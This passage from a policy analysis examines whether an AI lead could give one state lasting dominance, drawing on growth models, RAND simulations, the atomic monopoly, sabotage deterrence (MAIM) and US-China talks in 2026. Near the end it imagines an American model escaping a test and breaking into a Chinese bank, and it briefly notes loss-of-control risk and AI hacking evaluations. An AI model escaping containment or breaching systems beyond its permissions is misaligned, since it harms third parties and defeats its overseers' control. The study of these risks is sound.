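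Other governments would then have to believe that the United States had really stopped, after it had spent years trying to dominate them. They might suspect that it wanted a ban only to protect its lead. Even if they agreed to a ban, MIRI thinks a halt after a national project would be more likely to end in authoritarian lock-in than one that countries build together, because one country would already hold a decisive advantage. A pivot would be safest before that point, while the United States still needed other countries' help to make the halt work.

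## Can an early lead in AI become lasting dominance?

Countries that pioneer a technology rarely keep it to themselves. Britain opened the first intercity steam railway in 1830, and Belgium and Germany had their own steam railways by 1835. Economists call this spread "diffusion", whether it happens through trade, imitation, publication or theft. A single-state plan works only if AI spreads more slowly than railways did, or at least slowly enough for the leader to impose a settlement first.

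Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay by Tom Davidson, explores whether the leading country could become dominant without attacking anyone, by growing until every other economy was tiny compared with its own.

### Growth that keeps speeding up

Today's economies grow roughly exponentially. If two countries both grow at 3% a year, the ratio between their sizes stays the same. Davidson thinks AGI could change this, because a country could add workers by building chips and robots, then use the extra output to build more of them. Its growth rate would then rise as its economy expanded. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

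He illustrates the idea with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is the number of years and k is a constant. An economy that follows this equation always grows at a rate of k times its current output, so larger economies grow faster. Suppose k is 0.01, the leader starts at 2 and the follower starts at 1:

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's growth rate |
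|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 10% |
| 48 | 50 | 1.92 | 26 | 50% |

The leader's share of their combined output rises from 67% to 96%. The leader's output becomes infinite in year 50, so the equation can only describe growth before some physical limit stops it.

The follower always reaches a given size exactly 50 years after the leader, but the ratio between their sizes rises because the leader grows by a larger factor in each successive 50 years. Much shorter delays can have the same effect. If two economies both grow at 3% a year and one is 50% larger, it is about 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times larger.

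### Trade and the need for half the world

Countries that trade with each other grow more as a single economy would, so the largest trading bloc should outgrow the others, even if the largest country is outside it. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it starts at 1 in Davidson's equation and the rest of the world, trading together, starts at 3, the American share falls from 25% to under 5% by year 30. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

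Davidson thinks an AI lead could raise the United States' share of world output above half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73% of the total. But Britain started at only about 1%, and its rise took centuries.

A lead of seven months, roughly the average American lead over China since 2023, would probably be too short to bring lasting dominance. Davidson guesses that soon after AGI, the world's machines and factories would double in about a year. If American output grew at that rate for seven months while everyone else's stood still, the American share of world output would rise from 25% to about 33%. To pass half in that time, American output would have to double about every four months. Davidson has since said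 that growth this fast is more plausible if an intelligence explosion in software comes first.

The United States and its allies in the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce about 50.5% of world output, so they could try together to turn an early lead in AI into lasting dominance. Losing Australia alone would reduce their share to 49%. A plan that depends on all of them is not really a single-state plan.

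No country makes everything it needs, so a country leading in AI would still depend on trade. Davidson imagines the United States trying to make advanced chips without ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print them. Cutting off trade might reduce every country's output to a third, but a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards. It could also reduce its dependence gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms. Davidson suggests that a few weeks of slower growth would matter little if output eventually doubled every week. But most of the loss would come before the country's economy was growing that fast, and it might fall mainly on chips, which the leader needs more than anything else.

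### How copying changes the result

Davidson finds the diffusion of technology the most convincing objection. Japan and China caught up quickly in the twentieth century partly because they could adopt technologies others had already invented. AI developers copy each other too. He says that just by announcing o1, an early reasoning model, with a graph of its performance, OpenAI made similar systems much easier to build.

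If copying closes half of the difference between the two growth rates in the example, the leader is six times larger than the follower in year 48, instead of 26 times. If copying closes the whole difference, the ratio stays at two, and if the follower can grow faster than the leader, the ratio shrinks. But partial copying doesn't delay the leader much. When it closes half of the difference, the ratio still reaches 26 just before year 50, about two years later than without copying.

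AI might speed up invention more than copying. If the leader's AI invents new machines a hundred times faster than people can, while engineers elsewhere still need a year to take one apart and reproduce it, their copies will be obsolete. But a follower with good AI could use it for copying, which is easier than inventing because there is a working example to study. A large lead in AI would therefore be much easier to keep than a small one.

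Davidson expects a lot of diffusion by default, because AI is most valuable in combination with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. An American superintelligence might tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany. American companies would compete to make such deals, and if their government forbade this, Chinese companies might take the customers. To outgrow the rest of the world, the United States would have to block many profitable sales, which would make it poorer for a while but raise its share of future output. Shutting out other democracies would also offend many Americans.

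This is a problem for plans that rely on benefit-sharing, because the chips and factories used to persuade other countries to accept American leadership would also help those countries keep up.

The last objection Davidson considers is that a bloc's success would set a precedent for splitting it. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. The second answer is stronger. In the bloc of American allies, the United States alone would have almost half of the output, so its partners would have good reason to worry about being outgrown next.

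He concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world, but only if it had more than half of world output and made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks a coalition trying to outgrow authoritarian countries is the most likely to do this. A small group that had seized power in the United States might also try.

Space could make such a lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system would control vastly more resources than everyone else combined. Without space, a country with 90% of world output would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and others could catch up. Claiming 90% of the solar system's energy first would prevent that. But a country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, unless being first let it take nearly everything,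 which Davidson leaves open. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to claim territory in space, though a country that powerful could ignore it.

### RAND's model of a widening gap

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models competition between a leader and a follower. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback keeps widening its margin until the follower can't catch up. This is different from being able to coerce the follower, and Sytsma takes no position on whether one would lead to the other.

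His model tracks four gaps between the two sides:

- Technology (Δx): how capable their AI is.
- Deployment (Δz): how widely they use it.
- Hardware (Δh): how much computing equipment they have to run it.
- Capital (Δκ): how much other equipment and how many buildings they have per person.

Each gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides, so a gap of zero means they are equal. The income gap is 0.3Δκ + 0.7(Δx + Δz). Hardware affects income indirectly, by limiting how much AI each side can use.

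In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, the technology gap changes at a rate of λₓΔx + βΔz, and the deployment gap at a rate of ρΔx + λ_zΔz. A negative λ means that a gap tends to close by itself, for example because the follower copies the leader. β measures how much developers learn from wider use, and ρ measures how much better AI increases use. The lead fades if both of these conditions hold:

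- λₓ + λ_z < 0
- λₓλ_z > βρ

For a lead to fade, the gaps must on balance tend to close on their own, and this tendency must be stronger than the boost they give each other. Suppose both λs are −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. A twofold income lead that comes equally from technology and deployment falls to about 1.4-fold in seven years. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, and the same lead grows to fourfold in seven years and 16-fold in 14. Copying is equally strong in both cases, so a lead can compound even though the technology spreads.

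Scarce hardware slows the leader, but the follower may still not catch up. A richer leader can buy more hardware, use more AI, learn more from using it and become richer still, which Sytsma calls a hardware-reinvestment loop. Slow investment in other capital delays the income gap but doesn't stop a technology gap from compounding.

The most powerful feedback comes from AI that improves AI, which makes λₓ positive. Because λ_z is always negative in Sytsma's simulations, λₓλ_z is then negative and the second condition can't hold. Even weak self-improvement therefore makes the lead compound, though perhaps very slowly.

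### What the simulations found

Because nobody knows the true values, Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges. He gave the leader a head start of three, six, 12 or 24 months and let investment respond either quickly or slowly, which makes eight combinations. His totals imply 4,000 runs, or 500 for each combination. The results after 20 simulated years were as follows, with fast investment first in each cell and slow investment second:

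| Head start | Lead fades | Lead compounds but stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% / 23.6% | 33.8% / 37.6% | 45.8% / 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% / 22.2% | 27.0% / 33.0% | 52.8% / 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% / 20.0% | 22.8% / 34.4% | 56.6% / 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% / 20.2% | 16.4% / 21.4% | 62.0% / 58.4% |

Overall, the lead compounded in about 79% of runs and reached 100-fold in about 51%. If two economies start out equal, a 100-fold gap after 20 years requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. In the milder cases, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher after 20 years. A longer head start widened the gap but hardly affected whether the lead compounded.

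These shares depend on how Sytsma sampled λₓ, so they shouldn't be read as probabilities. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed self-improving AI, and the lead compounded in all of those. Of the 2,024 runs in which the gap reached 100-fold, 1,942 had self-improving AI. The hardware-reinvestment loop caused the gap in 80 of the rest, and feedback between deployment and learning caused it in the other two. By a rough calculation, the gap reached 100-fold in 78% of runs with self-improving AI and only about 5% of runs without it.

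Sytsma's upper limit of 0.50 for λₓ comes from a chain of estimates. AI software has been doubling in efficiency about every six months. He assumes that automated research would make progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after others have copied what they can. This last figure is an assumption about diffusion, so the model can't settle Davidson's main uncertainty. If rivals could copy the whole speed-up, self-improvement would give the leader no lasting advantage.

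### Whether acting in time helps

Sytsma then took the runs that reached 100-fold and tested what would happen if the follower intervened when the gap was still fivefold. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to hardware and slows its research. "Ecosystem containment" limits how widely other countries use the leader's AI. The figures show how often each policy kept the gap below 100-fold for the full 20 years:

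| Policy | Strength | With self-improving AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Acting earlier helped most when AI improved itself. In that case, strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the follower started early enough, but its success rate fell quickly with delay. When it failed, it postponed the 100-fold gap by only 1.3 years on average. The percentages in the last column are less certain because they come from only about 80 runs.

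Full-stack denial is the strongest policy in the model, and the United States, today's leader, could use it much more easily than China could. China would find it difficult because the United States and its allies control most of the supply chain for advanced chips, although China's dominance of rare-earth processing gives it some leverage.

### What the model leaves out

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human workers in every task. He shows that the leader could still widen its lead if some tasks required people, though those tasks would slow the process. He also assumes that nobody misuses AI or loses control of it, so even a leader that ends a run with a 100-fold lead still controls its AI. This is a large omission for a theory of victory, since the self-improvement that produces the largest leads may also be the most dangerous kind of progress.

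The strength of each feedback also stays fixed for 20 years. In reality, followers might copy more intensively as the gap grew, which could keep the gap from growing past some very large size. The model has no explicit trade in goods and services, and no alliances. Davidson's argument suggests that followers who traded with each other would do better than Sytsma's single follower.

*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* adds that a leader becomes dominant if its power starts to sustain itself before its rivals can recognise the threat and join forces. A transition that takes ten years is therefore much less likely to produce a dominant state than one that takes months. In Sytsma's runs with self-improving AI, the gap took about ten years on average to reach 100-fold. That would probably give rivals time to form a coalition, unless the leader could disable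 them much sooner.

### The evidence in late 2026

AI is improving quickly enough for short leads to matter. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. This length grew about threefold a year before 2024, but by early 2026 it was growing about tenfold a year, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A model seven months behind the leader could handle tasks about half as long as the leader's at the older pace, but only about a quarter as long at the newer one.

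But if China's lag has shrunk to four months, as Epoch AI's recent estimate for open models suggests, Chinese models can still handle tasks nearly half as long as the leading American models can. On these figures, diffusion has roughly kept up with faster progress, and the American lead is not yet compounding. This evidence is weak because it leaves out unreleased models and relies on narrow tests. METR found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

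Independent discovery can also spread a technology. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected algorithms. Two days earlier, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's cyber agency had confirmed that a new discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in current use.

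Even if security stops a rival from stealing a discovery, the rival can still make the same discovery with its own AI. The weaknesses had always been in the mathematics, where anyone capable enough could find them. This suggests that a single developer can't count on keeping a breakthrough to itself. It is weaker evidence about a single country, because both companies are American. The companies are also keeping the dates of their discoveries secret, so outsiders can't tell whether one was days or months ahead of the other.

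Chinese AI models have also helped find cryptographic weaknesses. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Less than four months later, TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) reported that an internal model at the Chinese company MiniMax had helped find attacks on other experimental schemes. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reported that researchers in Finland and China had used Chinese models to help find 63 flaws in technologies meant to withstand future computers. These results suggest that the ability to look for such weaknesses has spread, though they don't show that a Chinese developer has found the ones the American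 companies are keeping secret.

The American government also chose to give up some of the advantage. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the National Security Agency publicly called for faster encryption upgrades on 2 December, citing private disclosures from AI companies. A state seeking dominance might have stayed silent and used the disclosed weaknesses to read its rivals' messages. The public warning helps everyone protect themselves, but every other developer can also learn from it that there are weaknesses to find.

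### Measuring whether a lead compounds

A lead is usually measured by how many months the follower is behind, but this can't distinguish a temporary lead from a compounding one. In Davidson's equation, the delay stays at exactly 50 years while the ratio between the economies rises from 2 to 26. The ratio is a better measure. The lead is compounding if the leader's growth advantage increases as the ratio rises, while the follower is catching up if that advantage shrinks.

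Analysts would also have to distinguish a lead that grows through feedback from one that grows through outside help. If the American lead widened only because of new limits on chip sales to China, it might stop widening once China made its own chips. Sytsma recommends tracking how quickly each side deploys AI, how intensively it invests in hardware and how much its AI improves through use. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* suggests tracking each country's share of the world's AI computing power. This measure would help detect a hardware-reinvestment loop but could miss an intelligence explosion that came from better software.

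Since self-improvement was behind nearly all of the largest gaps in Sytsma's runs, the most useful measurement would be how much each side's best AI speeds up that side's own research. If each new generation gave American developers a larger boost than their Chinese competitors got, and the difference kept growing, the lead would be compounding. The lead would probably be temporary if Chinese developers got the same boost a few months later and the difference stopped growing. Public tests can't measure this, because the leading companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them. A government would need research data from its own companies and good intelligence about foreign ones, while the gap was still small enough for that information to change its decisions.

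## Would rival states give way, sabotage or fight?

A state's lead in AI can compound only while rivals don't interfere. The closest precedent is the period from 1945 to 1949, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. The Soviet Union rejected the American terms and built its own bomb, rather than giving way or attacking.

### The atomic monopoly

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later became famous for campaigning against nuclear weapons, wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly while it lasted. Between 1945 and 1948 he argued for an American-led alliance that would control atomic weapons and press the Soviet Union to join. If Stalin refused, Russell was willing to threaten war and, in some versions of his argument, to fight one. He thought the threat would probably be enough. He also believed that the West would win a war fought soon, terrible as it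 would be, whereas a later war with atomic bombs on both sides might end civilisation. Aschenbrenner's plan for superintelligence similarly relies on a rival accepting terms once resistance looks hopeless.

The American government tried an offer instead. In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, published a plan for international control of atomic energy. The Acheson-Lilienthal report argued that inspectors alone could not police national nuclear industries, because the same plants could serve power stations or bombs. It proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread the plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have about a year's warning and plants of their own.

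Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations that June, added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the bombs destroyed first and the veto kept. The Soviet Union would have opened itself to inspection while America still had its bombs under Baruch's plan, while under Gromyko's the United States would have disarmed with little means of checking what a closed country was doing. The UN's atomic commission approved the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet participation, and Soviet physicists had started their first reactor five days before the vote.

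Some Americans favoured using force to stop other countries from building atomic weapons. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make them before the work got far. President Truman's government never adopted this idea, and in 1950 he publicly called preventive war a weapon of dictators. The American monopoly had already ended by then, as the Soviet Union had tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. Three weeks after the test, before analysts had confirmed it, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

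### Why the monopoly gave so little leverage

The United States had only nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. It kept them in pieces, and a team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one. Only about 30 bombers could carry them.

Even with more bombs, the United States would still have faced a Soviet army that could have overrun Western Europe. In 1949 an American military committee studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill about 2.7 million people and destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry, but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the army's advance. Stalin was also willing to test American resolve. When he blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, the United States sent bombers to Britain, but they could not carry atomic weapons. It broke the blockade with an airlift, without using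 or openly threatening to use the bomb.

Spies shortened the American nuclear monopoly, and historians often estimate that they saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. American politics also limited what the government could do. Voters wanted their soldiers home, and the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. Killing millions of civilians to prevent a weapon that did not yet exist would have been very hard to justify to Americans or their allies.

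Superintelligence might remove several of these limits. The owner could run as many copies as its chips allowed, and the copies might find hidden projects and disable them without killing anyone. That would make a preventive attack much easier for a democracy to accept. But an AI monopoly could be more fragile than the American nuclear monopoly was. The Soviet Union still had to build a plutonium industry even after Fuchs supplied drawings, whereas a spy who stole model weights would have the finished system. Stalin had no practical way to bomb the atomic plants in Tennessee and Washington State, while hackers can now attack data centres from another continent. China and Russia also already have nuclear weapons, which Stalin lacked when Baruch made his offer.

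### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals would sabotage a state's bid for AI monopoly before it was complete, because they would lose whether it succeeded or failed. If the leading state controlled its superintelligence, rivals would be at its mercy, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

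A government that wanted to stop a foreign project could escalate in steps:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing and where it is vulnerable.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training data, the model weights or the production of chips. Training runs often go wrong anyway, which helps to hide the sabotage.
3. Hackers openly attack power supplies or the systems that cool the chips.
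4. Missiles, drones or saboteurs destroy data centres.
5. The government threatens targets unrelated to AI or begins wider hostilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the fourth step would probably be unnecessary, because cyberattacks could do enough damage. They recommend that states improve their cyberattack capabilities and build large data centres far from cities, so that fewer people die if cyberattacks fail and a physical strike follows.

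Sabotage differs from nuclear retaliation, which can come after an attack, because it works only if it comes before the rival has finished its AI project. The saboteur therefore needs to know how close the project is to success, and may have to attack repeatedly. Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran, destroyed about 1,000 uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and later installed many more. If an AI project recovered as quickly, one successful attack might delay it by only a few months.

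Governments have also held back when they had strong reasons to strike. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, and Soviet officials considered it in 1969. Neither country attacked, although both were far stronger than China. These cases weaken the claim that rivals would certainly attack, but a small Chinese arsenal threatened the superpowers much less than an American monopoly on superintelligence would threaten China.

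### Visibility, thresholds and hidden computing

To deter a project, rivals must be able to detect it. Large data centres are visible from space, and Hendrycks and colleagues believe that a single unknown flaw in a phone or a workplace messaging app could be enough to spy on most AI companies. They add that a government could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. AI inspectors might one day examine a project's code on site and report only whether it followed the rules, without revealing any secrets. But satellites cannot detect a better algorithm. If an intelligence explosion came mainly from software, it could begin on chips already in use for serving customers.

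Even a well-informed rival might not know when to act. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a government could attack a harmless commercial project or wait until it was too late. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to say in advance how they would escalate, and to distinguish dangerous projects from acceptable ones, such as data centres that run consumer services. The start of automated AI research seems the most natural threshold, but AI already does a growing share of the research at the leading American companies, so there may be no clear starting point. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that MAIM already describes the situation of the AI powers. That claim is hard to check because successful covert sabotage would look like bad luck.

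A state could also try to protect its computing power by burying data centres or spreading the training across many sites. Attackers could respond by targeting power lines, software and staff or, as the last step of the escalation, by threatening something else the state values. Burying a data centre would take years, and rivals could see the construction and strike before it was finished. Spreading out the training is probably the better defence against missiles, though it gives hackers more ways in. After training, neither side gains much from destroying buildings, because the owner can keep copies of the weights anywhere it has chips.

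AI is making hacking easier. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is good evidence of offensive skill, but it does not show that either model could break into a guarded national project defended by its own AI. It also suggests that the leader may be better at sabotage than its rivals, since the most capable hacking models are American. Mutual sabotage could therefore slow the followers more than the leader.

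### Two models of the choice

Katzke and Futerman think states could avoid both sabotage and war, because each would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do so. They call this a trust dilemma. In their example, the first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is China's:

| | China holds back | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US builds** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

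The game they describe has two stable outcomes, one where both countries hold back and one where both build, because in each case neither country gains by changing course alone. Their printed table swaps the 0 and the 2, which must be a mistake, because with those payoffs holding back would be best whatever the rival did.

With these numbers, the United States should hold back if it thinks China is more than about 11% likely to do the same. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still work. But this assumes that a country holding back alone would do only slightly worse than it would in a race. If its payoff were −20 instead of 0, the United States would need to be about 72% confident that China would hold back. People who expect superintelligence to be decisive may well think the payoff is that low. Katzke and Futerman could answer that the race itself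 risks war and extinction, so its payoff should be very low too.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, starts with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. These illustrative numbers have the same structure:

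| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The models differ on what a country gains by taking advantage of a cooperative rival. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, a country that builds alone gets 2 instead of the 10 it would get by cooperating, because it still risks war, loss of control and the end of its democracy. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country that sabotages alone gets 4 instead of 3. Better verification would solve the trust dilemma but not, by itself, the prisoner's dilemma, where a country would want to cheat even if it were certain that the other was cooperating.

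*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), another RAND report, puts both possibilities into one model. Two countries each choose between careful and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the careful country finishes first with probability x, which is below 0.5. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. Accelerating alone raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B) before the loss of c, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than c.

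Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.3 × 80, or 24. One country's payoffs are as follows:

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 74 | 44 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |
| It is careful alone | 26 | −4 |

When the shared cost is 10, accelerating is always better. When it is 40, a country should be careful if it is more than 60% confident that its rival will be careful too. So the disagreement over whether a race is a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma is mostly about how dangerous the race is compared with the prize for winning it. Leaders' beliefs about the danger and the prize matter more than the true values. A Lowy Institute article argues that states will race even towards a probable catastrophe if they think losing would be worse.

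Root also extends his analysis beyond a single decision. He finds that repeated rounds, the option of striking first, and "wonder weapons" that might follow an AGI breakthrough each make competition and instability worse. Cooperation can become possible, however, once he includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. The two papers are therefore closer than their opening tables suggest, because in both, restraint is possible when the race endangers the competitors themselves.

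Root's result for repeated rounds is surprising because repetition often helps rivals cooperate. Abraham and colleagues find that repetition can help in their model, especially while AGI is still unlikely to arrive soon. But their game ends when AGI arrives, so rivals can't retaliate after that.

They also show how the approach of AGI changes the incentives. If both countries must stick with one strategy until AGI arrives, careful development is stable when:

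q/(1 − q) × (gain − c) < C − F

Here q is the chance that AGI arrives in any one round, C is a country's payoff in a round without AGI when both are careful, and F is its payoff from accelerating alone. With a gain of 24 and a shared cost of 10, careful development is stable only if C exceeds F by at least 0.7 when q is 5%, or by at least 14 when q is 50%. If the shared cost is 40, careful development can be stable even when F exceeds C, by up to 0.8 if q is 5% or up to 16 if q is 50%. Imminent AGI therefore makes restraint harder for leaders who see it mainly as a prize, and easier for those who see it mainly as a danger.

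### Could AI remove a rival's nuclear deterrent?

The rewards in these models depend heavily on whether superintelligence could protect its owner from nuclear retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon, in his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that AGI would not enable a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence against a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could not test such a complicated operation in the real world, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver its bombs.

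The attack would also have to be extremely reliable. Suppose a country has 600 warheads, roughly what analysts estimate for China, and tries to use them all. An attacker that stopped 99% of them would still expect six to explode. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 600, it would need about a 99.98% chance of stopping each one, if the failures were independent. They might not be independent, since a cyberattack that disabled China's entire command system could stop hundreds of weapons together, but if it failed, hundreds might get through.

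Fearon's case is strongest for the first years after AGI. Much later, a superintelligence with a huge automated industry might build the sensors and interceptors that Aschenbrenner imagines. But the leader would need its advantage before rivals caught up, and those rivals would be improving their own forces in the meantime.

If Fearon is right, the United States could not safely force China or Russia to close their AI projects, however far ahead it was. China and Russia would also have less reason to attack an American project, but they might not believe he is right. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the collection, points out that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if the strike were technically impossible. A frightened government might also spread out its nuclear weapons, keep more of them ready to fire or make retaliation more automatic. In the 1980s the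 Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership. Such measures preserve a deterrent but make an accidental war more likely.

The contributors disagree about whether a fast race would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period when nobody knows what the other side has, so faster and more open progress might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. A secret crash programme would carry both risks, since its developers would be rushing and its rivals would not know what they had achieved.

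Mueller describes three ways to avert an attack on an AGI project: protect it so well that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or give rivals a reason to prefer the status quo. The threat of retaliation is weak against sabotage that nobody can trace. Protection is more useful, but rivals may read it as preparation for a monopoly, so it probably needs to come with reassurance.

Two other RAND proposals aim to make rivals less desperate. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to cripple and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win or slow the race. If China followed the same advice, it would have less need to attack,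 because it would expect to survive an American lead, but it would also be much harder to dominate.

Judging by the history and the models together, rival states seem less likely to surrender immediately or start an open war than to spy, covertly sabotage the project and rush to catch up. These responses are cheaper than war, and a government can start them without being sure how close the project is to success. Open attack becomes more plausible if a rival believes that the project is about to remove its deterrent and that covert methods have failed.

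### The American-Chinese talks of 2026

The two governments have started talking about some of these risks. During President Trump's visit to China in May, he and Xi agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In early June the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) still saw little sign of an arms control agreement.

After Xi visited Washington in September, China's official list of results, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), included an AI Dialogue, with its next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that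 the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

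Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. This is broader than the understanding President Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the new agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

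The incident channel could still be valuable. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, a quick call might persuade Beijing that it was an accident and not an attack. Sharing test methods might eventually matter more, because American and Chinese experts who saw the same dangerous behaviour could come to agree on the dangers of racing for both countries. At the September summit, however, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which suggests he thinks leading is worth the danger.

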